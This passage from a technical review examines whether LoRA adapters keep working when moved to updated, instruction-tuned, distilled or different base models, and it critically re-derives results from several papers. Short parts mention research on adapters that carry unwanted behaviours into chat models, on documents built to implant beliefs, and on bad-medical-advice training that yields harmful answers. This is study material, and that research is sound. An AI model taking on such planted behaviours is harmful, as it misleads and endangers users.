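Gu and colleagues then changed how they trained the adapter so that it would still work after the base model was updated. They compared fine-tuned versions of the old and new models and found similar activations in the attention layers but different ones in the MLP blocks. They therefore switched off random MLP units, and sometimes whole MLP blocks, while training the adapter on the old model, which kept it from relying on any one of them. When copied to Qwen2.5, this adapter scored 84.6% on GSM8K, almost as high as the native one. On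 the commonsense tests it averaged 84.3%, against 69.1% for an ordinary copied adapter and 85.1% for a native one. The training never used the new model, so a developer can prepare an adapter before it exists.

The type of adapter matters too. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, averaged 55.2% when copied and 87.8% when native. Unlike a plain LoRA file, a DoRA file also stores learned lengths for parts of the combined weight matrix, which may tie the adapter more closely to the old weights.

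### From a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and, in many recent models, reason at length. If θ_base and θ_post are the weights before and after, and Δ is an adapter's weight change learned on the pretrained model, then

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

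Loading the adapter into the assistant therefore gives the same model as adding the post-training to the adapted base. *Chat Vector* (2023) used this arithmetic in the other direction, adding the difference between Llama-2-chat and Llama 2 to a version of Llama 2 further pretrained in another language. The resulting model could follow instructions in that language without any instruction training in it. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) did the same with the weight difference that gives a model its reasoning ability, scaled by an adjustable factor. Both differences are task vectors that cover the full weight matrices.

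In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one ordinary adapter for mathematics and another for programming on Llama-2-7B, then loaded both into Llama-2-chat. They tested mathematics with MathQA, which is multiple-choice, and programming with MBPP, which requires working code.

| Score (%) | Llama 2 alone | Llama 2 with its adapter | Llama-2-chat alone | Llama-2-chat with the copied adapter |
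|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MathQA) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 17.4 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 12.4 |

The mathematics adapter raised the chat model's score by 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 on its own base. The coding adapter raised its own base's score by 2.4 points but lowered the chat model's by 1.4. Liu and colleagues trained no native adapters on Llama-2-chat, so the lift on Llama 2 is the nearest available comparison. By that measure, the mathematics adapter kept 88% of its lift and the coding adapter kept −58%. These percentages are fragile because the lifts are so small. MBPP's standard test set has 500 problems, so the coding adapter's loss amounts to about seven programs. Unwanted behaviours trained into an adapter also carried over to the chat model.

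A copied adapter can outperform a native one, because narrow training can damage an assistant. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 2,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 16.8% without an adapter, 8.9% with a native one, and 18.0% with one trained on the pretrained Llama and copied across. Copying was clearly better than native training, but it added only about a point to the score without an adapter. Recovered lift is not meaningful here because the native adapter's lift is negative.

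With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was much stronger to begin with, the copied adapter lowered the score from 41.3% to 38.0%, and native training lowered it further, to 21.2%. Copied adapters also hurt performance at every other size of Qwen2.5 that Ruan and colleagues tried, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Copying raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on three medical tests from 62.6% to 65.1%, but all of the gain came from one test.

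Ruan and colleagues got better results by weighting each token of the training answers by the probability that the instruction-tuned model assigned to it. They still trained the adapter on the pretrained model, but the weighting discouraged it from learning things that conflicted with the instruction-tuned model's behavior. When copied to the instruction-tuned models, these adapters reached 22.0% on Llama and 42.9% on Qwen. Unlike Gu and colleagues' method, this one needs access to the target model before training.

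Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, copied adapters to avoid another kind of damage. Safety researchers sometimes train a model on invented documents to give it a belief or habit they can study. Nutter and colleagues used such documents to train adapters on pretrained models, loaded the adapters into the instruction-tuned versions and compared them with native adapters. They measured how far the models treated companies and other things invented in the documents as real, and how strongly their answers showed the intended behaviour. The table gives averages over four behaviours, on a scale of 0 to 100.

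| Model and measure | No adapter | Copied adapter | Native adapter | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, belief | 25.1 | 98.1 | 95.1 | 104% |
| Qwen3-14B, behaviour | 24.5 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, belief | 38.5 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 105% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, behaviour | 27.2 | 42.5 | 74.6 | 32% |

Beliefs transferred completely, but behaviour transferred only partly, and much less on Llama than on Qwen. Copied adapters had milder side effects than natively trained ones. After native training, Qwen gave a 53% chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, is real, compared with 18% with a copied adapter and 3% with no adapter. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights and extensive post-training, the copied adapter produced the intended behaviour about as strongly as the native one, though this test covered only one behaviour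 and one training run.

The results changed when the training data consisted of conversations. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. With a native adapter, 15.0% of Qwen3-14B's answers to such questions were harmful. With an adapter trained on the same conversations but copied from the pretrained model, 0.13% were harmful at the adapter's trained strength and 15.8% at three times that strength. The model's answers stayed coherent at the higher strength.

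The need for extra strength fits the earlier example of rotated coordinates, where a mismatch weakened the useful part of the correction. Increasing the adapter's strength restores that part but also amplifies the errors, so it helps only while the mismatch is small. Nutter and colleagues found that copied adapters needed extra strength only with chat-format data. Even with such data the need isn't universal, since *Constitutional adapters* found only marginal differences between copied and native adapters. Ruan and colleagues' small gains might have been larger at a higher strength, but they report only standard merging.

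### When copying works

Copying an adapter unchanged requires matrices with the same names and shapes, a condition that Qwen3.5-4B no longer met for Chen and colleagues. It works best when the two models share their starting weights. Gu and colleagues expect it to fail between models that a developer pretrained separately, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and they do not claim that their own training method solves this. Among models that share starting weights, copying is more likely to succeed when their current weights are more similar, but the amount of further training alone is a poor guide. When Xu and colleagues updated a model four times in succession, the old adapter worked best on the last version, which had the most further training. They suggest that this was because the last update used news articles, which resembled the model's original training data. The direction of copying between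 two models can also matter, as Sweeney found with sentiment adapters.

The stage of post-training seems to matter less. Nutter and colleagues trained one adapter on a checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B, an open model released with its intermediate checkpoints, from before any instruction tuning. They then loaded it into later checkpoints from two separate branches, one for ordinary chat and one for reasoning, and it worked on all of them. Its behaviour score on the final chat model was 42.4, against 57.0 for a native adapter, and on the final reasoning model it was 51.0, against 55.1.

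Short answers and broad beliefs transfer more reliably than long generated text, but there are exceptions on both sides, so users should test a copied adapter on their actual task. They should test the target model without the adapter and with it at several strengths, because an adapter that seems to have no effect at its trained strength may work well at two or three times that strength.

An adapter that performs poorly when copied can still shorten training for someone who has the task data. Xu and colleagues measured how long an updated Llama-3.1-8B took to reach 91% accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Training a new adapter from scratch took about 71 hours. Starting from the copied adapter took about 32 hours, judging from their figures. Their own method, which adjusts the old adapter's strength and blends in the base model's update before training,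 took 8 hours.

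## Reuse of shared adapters in practice

People who make images with AI copy adapters between models every day, on a far larger scale than any experiment. In *Stylus*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2024) counted more than 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, a family of open text-to-image models, on the sharing site Civitai. Most were LoRAs. Hobbyists also fine-tune Stable Diffusion models and share the resulting checkpoints, such as Realistic Vision for photographic images and Counterfeit for anime. Checkpoints derived from the same release are sibling fine-tunes.

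The popularity of reusing adapters on other base models suggests that it often works, but not how well it works. People tend to post their good images and discard the rest, makers advertise adapters with sample pictures, and nobody counts the adapters that users try on a new checkpoint and delete.

### One adapter for many fine-tunes

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, typically over a few dozen steps. In *LCM-LoRA*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained an adapter solely to reduce this to about four steps. They used distillation, which here means training a model to reach in a few steps the result that the original reaches in many, and stored the change as a LoRA. They describe it as a universal accelerator for fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models and other people's adapters.

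To combine the accelerator with a painting style, they add both weight changes to the base model:

θ = θ_base + 0.8 τ_style + 1.0 τ_speed

Here τ_style comes from an ordinary style adapter, and neither adapter gets further training. Adding a style adapter to a base model creates a sibling fine-tune, so this is a test of copying, though probably a mild one.

The accelerator is universal only among fine-tunes of the same base model. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained separate ones for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, and SSD-1B, Segmind's smaller model derived from SDXL. The evidence is also thin. They show sample images they selected of several styles on SDXL at different numbers of steps, but give no quality scores for the combinations.

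### A measured study of a public collection

The *Stylus* study collected 75,000 public LoRAs and measured what they add to Realistic Vision and Counterfeit, both fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its software chooses adapters for each prompt. A vision-language model first writes a new description of each adapter from its sample images, because many makers' descriptions are missing or wrong. A text search then finds 150 candidates for the prompt, a language model chooses among them, and the software merges the chosen adapters into the checkpoint at reduced strength.

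Four raters compared images made with and without the chosen adapters. They preferred the images made with adapters about 68% of the time on Realistic Vision and 59% to 62% of the time on Counterfeit. Luo, Wong and colleagues also computed two automatic scores on Realistic Vision. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better), and FID measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is better).

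| Adapters merged into the checkpoint | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.22 | 23.96 |
| Three at random | 26.34 | 24.39 |
| The three closest matches from the text search | 24.93 | 24.68 |
| Chosen by the full system | 27.25 | 22.05 |

Well-chosen adapters therefore improved a checkpoint that few of their makers can have trained on. Random ones had little effect, which the researchers attributed to the adapters changing concepts that the prompt did not mention. The text search did worse than chance at matching prompts. For example, it picked adapters for elephant characters from films, which made ordinary elephants look unrealistic. This damage is also evidence of transfer, because an adapter with no effect on the new checkpoint could not have caused it.

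The adapters also pulled images away from the checkpoint's own style. To counter this, the researchers added words such as "realistic, high quality" to the prompts. They report doing this only for images made with adapters, so the extra words may explain some of the raters' preference. The study measures lift but not recovered lift, because it has no native adapters for the two checkpoints.

### Failures on distilled video models

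An adapter can work poorly even on a model derived from the one it was trained on. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Wan2.1, an open video model, in *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models*. Other developers have distilled Wan2.1 into versions that need fewer steps or can stream video as they generate it. They trained all the weights further without changing their shapes, so adapters made for Wan2.1 still load. But the adapter's style often weakens, and sometimes figures and scenes lose their structure.

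To find out why, the researchers decomposed each weight matrix W of the original model as USVᵀ, a list of input directions (the columns of V), each connected to an output direction (a column of U) with a certain strength (an entry of S). Neither distillation nor the adapters changed the overall list of strengths by more than 0.3%. Their main effect was to mix directions, mostly ones of similar strength, which therefore form clusters.

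Any weight change Δ can be written in the same directions as

C = UᵀΔV

where the entry C(i, j) gives the strength of the new connection from input direction j to output direction i. Distillation concentrated its changes in a few clusters, mostly the strongest ones, while the adapters spread theirs widely. Where both changed the same connection, the changes could reinforce each other and overload it, or cancel out. Neither outcome was more common overall.

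The repair that Wang, Zhong and colleagues propose, Cluster-Aware Spectral Arbitration (CASA), computes a new adapter from the old one and the weights of both models. It first finds the clusters that distillation changed most and treats connections into or out of them as heavily used. It then applies different rules to different connections, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Connection | Distillation's change | Adapter's change | Total after copying | Total with CASA |
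|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly used | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavily used, same sign | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Heavily used, opposite signs | −3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

On lightly used connections, CASA cancels distillation's change and restores the adapter's (restoration), so the model there behaves like the original Wan2.1 with its adapter. On heavily used connections where the two changes overlap strongly and have the same sign, it keeps only the larger (arbitration). Elsewhere it copies the adapter's change unchanged. It then compresses the result back into a pair of small matrices, which can only approximate the intended totals because distillation's changes are not generally low-rank.

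Restoration undoes part of the distillation, but this seems to do little harm. When the researchers removed distillation's changes outside the busier half of the clusters, the videos lost some detail but stayed coherent. The approach also resembles the best setting Xu and colleagues found for language models, which weakened the base model's update and strengthened the old adapter.

The tests used public style adapters. An automatic rater scored the quality of the videos, and a second measure compared their style with that of videos from the original model with the same adapter. These are the results for two adapters on FastWan, a distilled version with 1.3 billion weights:

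| Method | Quality: Steamboat Willie | Quality: Jinx | Style (%): Steamboat Willie | Style (%): Jinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 1.27 | 1.46 | 78.35 | 68.17 |
| ProLoRA | 1.30 | 1.63 | 60.15 | 52.30 |
| Restoration only | 1.23 | 1.45 | 80.98 | 70.15 |
| Arbitration only | 1.60 | 1.49 | 77.68 | 67.56 |
| Full CASA | 1.58 | 1.51 | 81.49 | 70.28 |

Restoration brings back style and arbitration mostly improves quality, as the theory predicts. ProLoRA, which projects the adapter onto the new model's weights without accounting for these conflicts, lost far more style than plain copying did. Its quality score on Jinx may be higher simply because a weaker style disturbs the video less.

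Across eight pairings of an adapter with a distilled Wan model, CASA raised style similarity by 0.8 to 3.1 points in seven and lowered it by 0.9 points in the other. Quality rose in six pairings and fell slightly in two. The gains were generally smaller on the models with 14 billion weights. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, which is from a different model family, style similarity rose from 75.83 to 77.52 and quality from 1.77 to 1.82.

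These are modest improvements over copying. The comparison leaves out native adapters and the distilled models without an adapter, so it can't show how much of each adapter's effect was lost in copying. ProLoRA's low style scores suggest that the copied adapters still had a considerable effect.

CASA needs little compute. For the larger model, preparation takes about 48 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and each adapter then takes about a minute. But it also needs the source model's weights, so someone who has only the adapter file cannot use it.

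### Moving to a new architecture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL have different layers and widths, so an adapter for one does not fit the other. In *X-Adapter*, Ran, Cun and colleagues (2023) keep the adapter on a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and use small trained networks to convert that copy's activations into corrections for SDXL. They trained these networks once, on 300,000 images and without any adapters. During image generation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs alone for the first fifth of the steps, and then both models run together.

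The conference version of *X-Adapter* (2024) tested two style adapters, one of which produces black-and-white line drawings. In the baseline, the old model drew a picture with the adapter, then SDXL finished it after noise was added. X-Adapter scored 0.83 for similarity to the old model's style, against 0.72 for the baseline, and its FID was slightly better (29.88 against 30.11). Five users rated its style 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for the baseline. X-Adapter was worse at preserving a particular person's identity when it transferred other kinds of add-on.

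X-Adapter lets people use an old adapter with a new model, but the adapter still runs on its original base model, so they need that model's weights too. If anything, this design suggests that a LoRA needs the activations it was trained on.

*A4A* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) transfers a different kind of adapter, IP-Adapter, without using the old model. IP-Adapter lets a user supply a reference picture of a person or object. It has its own image encoder and attention layers, so it can process the picture without running the image model. A4A takes the features from all these layers, converts them with a trained network and feeds them to the new model's attention layers.

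On SDXL, the adapter transferred with A4A scored 0.513 for resemblance to the reference face, against 0.453 for the official SDXL version of IP-Adapter and 0.062 for X-Adapter. It matched the official version after about 500,000 training samples, compared with the official version's 64 million. The comparison may favor A4A because its training and test faces came from the same dataset.

Tu and colleagues also moved IP-Adapter to PixArt-Alpha, a transformer, whereas both Stable Diffusion models use an older convolutional design. The transferred adapter preserved faces much better than an IP-Adapter trained from scratch on PixArt-Alpha for the same time. But both had seen only about 240,000 samples, less than 1% of the official adapter's training, so the one trained from scratch was a weak baseline.

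The method does not work for LoRAs, because a LoRA has no encoder and produces nothing to convert until a model runs with it. All the successful cases of LoRA copying above are between sibling models, and there is little evidence from image generation that a LoRA can work on a different architecture without its original model.

### What software checks when it loads an adapter

Users of language models also share adapters. Software could in principle stop them from loading one on the wrong model, but PEFT largely leaves this to the user because it treats the base model's name in the settings file as only a label. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* advises loading the base model with the same code as in training. A matrix of the wrong shape causes an error, but a missing one may cause only a warning. A user on Hugging Face's forum reported such a warning, and the missing matrices seemed to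 affect the model's output.

These checks cannot identify the right base model. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B belong to different families, but both have 32 layers, the same layer names and the same shapes for the matrices that adapters usually modify, so an adapter trained on one loads on the other without an error.

Hosting services add checks of their own. In April 2025, Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* listed four models that accepted customers' adapters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two instruction-tuned Gemma models. An adapter had to have a rank of at most 8 and a file smaller than 100 megabytes. Customers also had to add a line to the adapter's settings file giving the type as Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Cloudflare wrote that any adapter within these limits should generally work.

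The customer writes that line, and it names only a model family. An adapter trained on the pretrained Llama-2-7B meets the requirements for the chat model, and transfers between sibling models like these often succeed. But an adapter for the original LLaMA-7B also meets them. Meta pretrained that model separately from Llama 2 but used the same layer names and shapes, so the customer couldn't tell from the published requirements that the adapter was made for a different set of activations.

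## Experiments that translate an adapter using only model weights

Weight-only translation computes a new adapter from the old one and the weights of the two models, without training or data. It is intended for cases where the original training data is lost or the new model's matrices have a different shape. In theory, the correct translation needs maps between the two models' activations, but a weight-only method can't observe activations because it runs neither model. LoRA-X, ProLoRA and Cross-LoRA try to replace these maps using the singular value decomposition of the weight matrices.

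### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the technique that Wang, Zhong and colleagues used to split video models' weight matrices into input directions, output directions and strengths. An input direction, its output direction and its strength together form a channel. In symbols,

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ lists the strengths from largest to smallest. Within both U and V, the columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, so UᵀU = I and VᵀV = I.

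The matrix W with rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) turns three numbers into two. It has a channel of strength 3 that uses the first number and a channel of strength 1 that uses the second. Neither uses the third number, so it doesn't affect the output. The inputs that a matrix maps to zero form its null space, which for W contains every input whose first two numbers are zero. A truncated SVD keeps only the strongest channels, which here might be just the one of strength 3.

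Suppose an adapter for W has the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Projecting it onto the directions that W uses (computing UUᵀΔWVVᵀ) leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The projection deletes the 2, the adapter's largest entry, because the third input number does not affect W's output.

If a matrix is square and all its strengths are above zero, it has no null space. UUᵀ and VVᵀ are then both the identity, so projecting an adapter onto the matrix's directions does not change the adapter.

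### LoRA-X: rescaling the channels a model already has

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, do not translate ordinary adapters. They train a special kind,

ΔW = Ũ ΔΣ Ṽᵀ

where Ũ and Ṽ hold the directions of the base matrix's 320 strongest channels. These stay frozen, and training sets only the 320 numbers on the diagonal of ΔΣ. The adapter can therefore strengthen or weaken existing channels but cannot mix them or add new ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 it takes up 0.16 megabytes, against 34 for a rank-32 LoRA. The small file lists only changes in strength, so rebuilding ΔW from it requires the source model's weights.

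To transfer the adapter, the researchers rebuild ΔW and project it onto the directions of the target's matrix:

ΔW_t = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW_s V_t V_tᵀ

Before that, they check which layers correspond by measuring how much the strongest directions of two matrices overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its descendants was above 0.8. SSD-1B, which has fewer layers than SDXL, was harder to match. One of its blocks overlapped by less than 0.4 with the SDXL block of the same name but matched a block three places further on, so it received that block's adapter. Four blocks had no good match and received no adapter.

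The tests used small sets of images, each in one style. BlueFire has 54 images of subjects in blue flames, and Paintings has 90 images. The table gives HPSv2 scores, which estimate how much people would like an image and how well it fits the prompt. Two of the target models, Realistic Vision and SD Eff, are based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the other two are based on SDXL. SD Eff is a pruned model that the researchers made themselves.

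| Target model | BlueFire, native | BlueFire, transferred | Paintings, native | Paintings, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 3.0 | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.319 | 0.329 |
| SD Eff 1.0 | 0.296 | 0.307 | 0.298 | 0.292 |
| RealVisXL 3.0 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| SSD-1B | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.320 |

The transferred adapters do about as well as the native ones, but the paper doesn't report scores for the unadapted models. The same team's later ProLoRA paper gives scores for two of them on what appear to be the same prompts. For BlueFire, SD Eff scored 0.238 without an adapter and Realistic Vision 0.279, so the transferred adapters achieved the full improvement that native adapters gave. For Paintings, the unadapted models scored 0.284 and 0.311, and native adapters added only 0.014 and 0.008, too little for a useful comparison.

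LoRA-X may work partly because it copies some adapters directly. The published code sketch projects the source adapter's weight update, ΔW_s, using the target matrix's complete SVD, which leaves ΔW_s unchanged if the target matrix is square and has full rank. Only adapters on rectangular matrices change, such as those that process the text prompt in an image model.

Restricting the adapter to existing channels seems to help. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues trained an ordinary rank-32 LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and projected it onto SD Eff in the same way, it scored 0.247 on HPSv2, compared with 0.315 for a native LoRA and 0.238 for no adapter. An ordinary LoRA can use directions that a rectangular base matrix doesn't use, and the projection deletes the part of the LoRA in those directions, as it deleted the 2 in the example above.

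A simpler method applied the 320 changes in strength directly to the target's own channels, matching source and target channels in order of strength. On SD Eff this scored 0.124, far below the unadapted model. On SSD-1B it scored 0.296, almost the same as the 0.300 with projection. So even in closely related models, channels at the same position in this order do not reliably have the same function.

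A single text experiment transferred a LoRA-X adapter, trained on a collection of ChatGPT prompts, between two checkpoints of TinyLlama. The transferred adapter scored 0.882 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, compared with 0.861 for the native adapter. Scores this high on open-ended writing suggest the models had seen the reference texts in training. There is no score for the unadapted model.

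Farhadzadeh and colleagues do not claim successful transfer between different architectures. Their estimated transfer cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.5 within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family and within the SDXL family, and higher between the two.

### ProLoRA: carrying the null space across

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* introduces ProLoRA, a method from the Qualcomm team behind LoRA-X that handles ordinary adapters. ProLoRA pairs source and target matrices whose directions overlap by at least 0.8, then splits each adapter update into a part in the directions the source matrix uses and a part in that matrix's null space. It projects the first part onto the directions the target matrix uses and the second onto the target's null space, then adds the results.

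Preparation requires a full SVD of both models. Moving an adapter from SDXL to SSD-1B took 271 seconds on one data-centre graphics card.

An experiment with an origami style shows how much each step contributes. The researchers measured the style distance (CSD-MMD, lower is better) between images from SSD-1B and those it makes with a native adapter. The last column is the share of the unadapted model's distance that each method removes.

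| Adapter on SSD-1B | Style distance | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0% |
| Copied from SDXL by layer name | 0.197 | 18% |
| Copied from SDXL, layers paired by overlap | 0.166 | 31% |
| ProLoRA without the null-space part | 0.134 | 44% |
| ProLoRA with only the null-space part | 0.212 | 11% |
| Full ProLoRA | 0.025 | 90% |

HPSv2 would have missed this. SSD-1B scored higher with no adapter (0.271) than with the native origami adapter (0.244).

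Results were weaker in the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, where ProLoRA removed 27% to 68% of the distance across three styles and two targets. For adapters that teach SDXL a particular object, such as someone's dog, the team reported all the scores needed to calculate recovered lift. On DINOv2 image similarity, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter and 0.539 with a native one. It scored 0.475 with the copied adapter, recovering 66% of the lift, and 0.501 with ProLoRA, recovering 80%.

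ProLoRA's large lead in the origami test is hard to explain from its equations. A square matrix of full rank has no null space, so ProLoRA returns the copied adapter. For rectangular matrices, the printed null-space term keeps only what lies in the null space on both the input and output sides. A rectangular matrix of full rank has a null space on only one side, so the term is zero. In the example above, the printed formula would lose the 2, just as LoRA-X's projection does. Since removing the null-space part made the origami results much worse, the software presumably handles the two sides separately or treats very weak channels as part of the null space.

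Other researchers have not reproduced the lead over copying. In *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, copying between related models beat both ProLoRA and Cross-LoRA. ProLoRA also lost more style than copying did in video tests by Wang, Zhong and colleagues.

ProLoRA included small text tests that transferred rank-limited adapters from the later TinyLlama checkpoint to the earlier one. The adapters were for writing restaurant descriptions from structured data (E2E) and summarising chats (SAMSum).

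| Task and measure | Native | ProLoRA | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-1 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.763 |
| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-2 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.612 |
| Chat summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.346 | 0.343 | 0.321 |
| Chat summaries, ROUGE-2 | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.142 |

ProLoRA almost matches the native adapter, and copying does slightly worse. Without the unadapted model's scores, we can't tell whether copying lost a tenth of the adapter's improvement or most of it. The two checkpoints are also closely related, so this was an easy transfer.

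A translated adapter can also be a starting point for training. On the object task, an adapter that ProLoRA had moved to SSD-1B reached a CLIP-I image-similarity score of 0.746 after 250 steps of further training. Training from scratch took 1,000 steps to reach 0.745.

### Cross-LoRA's equations

LoRA-X and ProLoRA mostly transfer adapters within one model family. In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) claim to move adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models without data or training. Their method starts by computing truncated SVDs of the source and target matrices (equations 1 and 2), keeping 320 channels of each.

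1. Find the matrix P_U that makes ‖P_U U_s − U_t‖² as small as possible (equation 3), and the matrix P_V that does the same for V_s and V_t (equation 4).
2. Compute the "aligned" output directions Ũ = P_U U_s (equation 5).
3. Compute the aligned input directions Ṽ = P_V V_s (equation 6).
4. Project the adapter onto them: ΔW_t = Ũ(Ũᵀ ΔW_s Ṽ)Ṽᵀ (equation 7).

Equation 3 is a least-squares problem, and one can write down a solution by hand. Try P_U = U_t U_sᵀ. The columns of U_s are orthonormal, so U_sᵀU_s = I and

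P_U U_s = U_t U_sᵀ U_s = U_t

The error is exactly zero, so Ũ = U_t, and by the same argument Ṽ = V_t. The "aligned" source directions are therefore the target's own directions.

The fit is perfect for any two models, and would be even if we replaced the source model's weights with random numbers or shuffled the columns of U_s. It therefore doesn't show which source feature corresponds to which target feature. It pairs channels by their rank in strength, regardless of what they do.

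Putting U_t and V_t into equation 7 gives

ΔW_t = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW_s V_t V_tᵀ

The result no longer depends on the source model's weights. It is LoRA-X's projection using only 320 channels of the target model. If the two models have the same width, this copies the adapter and deletes everything outside those channels.

Equation 7 is undefined if the two models have different widths. For example, the update ΔW_s for a query matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 rows, but the matrix U_tᵀ for Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 columns, so the two cannot be multiplied. Xia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B (width 1,536), Qwen2.5-3B (2,048), Gemma-2-2B (2,304) and Llama-3.2-3B (3,072). These widths are all different, so their program must have done something other than equation 7. Their pseudocode, which projects the adapter's A and B separately, has the same dimension mismatch.

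They may have meant to apply the fitted maps to the adapter itself:

ΔW_t = P_U ΔW_s P_Vᵀ = U_t(U_sᵀ ΔW_s V_s)V_tᵀ

This method describes the adapter in terms of the source's ranked channels and rebuilds it on the target's channels of the same rank, so it can be applied to models of any widths. If the target were an exact rotated copy of the source, its tenth-strongest channel would be the source's tenth-strongest, rotated. Even then, the signs might not match, because reversing both directions of a channel leaves the matrix unchanged and SVD software picks one version arbitrarily. Separately trained models are not rotated copies of one another, and nothing makes their tenth channels serve the same function. The LoRA-X shortcut that scored 0.124 also matched channels by rank, and it failed between related models.

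Xia and colleagues argue that keeping 320 channels loses little because the adapter has a rank of only 16. But even a low-rank adapter's directions can lie mostly outside the channels that are kept. If they were spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, keeping 320 on each side would leave about a tenth of the adapter's size. Real adapters' directions are not spread evenly, so the loss could be smaller, but Xia and colleagues do not measure it.

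### Cross-LoRA's scores

The main experiment uses multiple-choice tests: the two ARC science exams, OpenBookQA (more elementary science) and HellaSwag. The table below converts the results into percentage points gained over the unadapted model. Each cell gives the native adapter's gain, then the transferred adapter's.

| Target model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
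| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.44 / +2.27 | −0.31 / +0.71 | −0.60 / 0.00 | +4.35 / +0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.11 / +3.76 | +0.76 / +0.20 | +1.00 / 0.00 | −1.54 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.43 / +0.01 | 0.00 / +0.02 | +0.20 / 0.00 | +0.85 / −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.19 / +0.34 | +0.02 / +0.02 | +0.60 / +0.20 | +2.00 / +0.15 |

Xia and colleagues report that transferred adapters gave an average relative gain of 0.848% over the unadapted models and native adapters gave 0.976%, and conclude that the two are close. But the sixteen percentages in their table average about 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for native ones, so by that count the transferred adapters gained about half as much.

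Either way, the native adapters gained too little for a fair test. Across the table they add 0.84 points on average, and three of them make the model worse. Complete success and complete failure of the transfer would therefore differ by less than a point, and an adapter that did nothing would have a retention of 98.8%. ARC-Challenge has about 1,000 test questions, so the sampling error on one score near 70% is about 1.4 points. Comparing two adapters on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but not enough to make gains of a few tenths of a point meaningful.

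The native adapters may have been weak because the researchers trained them for 600 steps (300 for HellaSwag) at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate Ramp Labs used for its native adapters. The models were also already tuned to follow instructions and did well on some of the tests. For example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 90.6% on ARC-Easy.

Seven of the sixteen transferred adapters changed accuracy by 0.02 points or less. Two results, Gemma and Llama on ARC-Challenge, account for nearly four fifths of the total gain. In the other fourteen, the transferred adapters recovered about 18% of the native adapters' gain. Leaving out the two best results is unfair to the method, but it shows how much the average depends on them.

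One possible reason for the near-zero changes is the scaling factor, α/r. Xia and colleagues trained the adapters with α = 32 and rank 16, a factor of 2, but they list α = 64 and rank 320 for the transferred adapters, a factor of 0.2. If their software applied these values in the usual way, without compensating elsewhere, the transferred adapters ran at a tenth of their trained strength.

To show that alignment matters, the Cross-LoRA paper compares its method with simple resizing, which stretches the adapter's matrices to fit the new model and ignores both models' weights. When an adapter was moved from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.2-3B, resizing scored 68.2% on ARC-Challenge, against 70.7% for Cross-LoRA and 68.4% for no adapter. On ARC-Easy, resizing scored 83.2% and Cross-LoRA 83.3%, both above the native adapter's 82.3%. The ARC-Easy differences are probably noise, since resizing should not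 beat proper training.

Xia and colleagues suggest that transfer works best between models with the same kind of attention and activation function. They treat Gemma as the poor match, although of these two features only its activation function differs from the others. Yet transfer from Gemma to Llama had the largest average gain they quote (2.63%), while transfer from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama, which they consider a good match, lost 0.20%.

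### The Ramp Labs re-test

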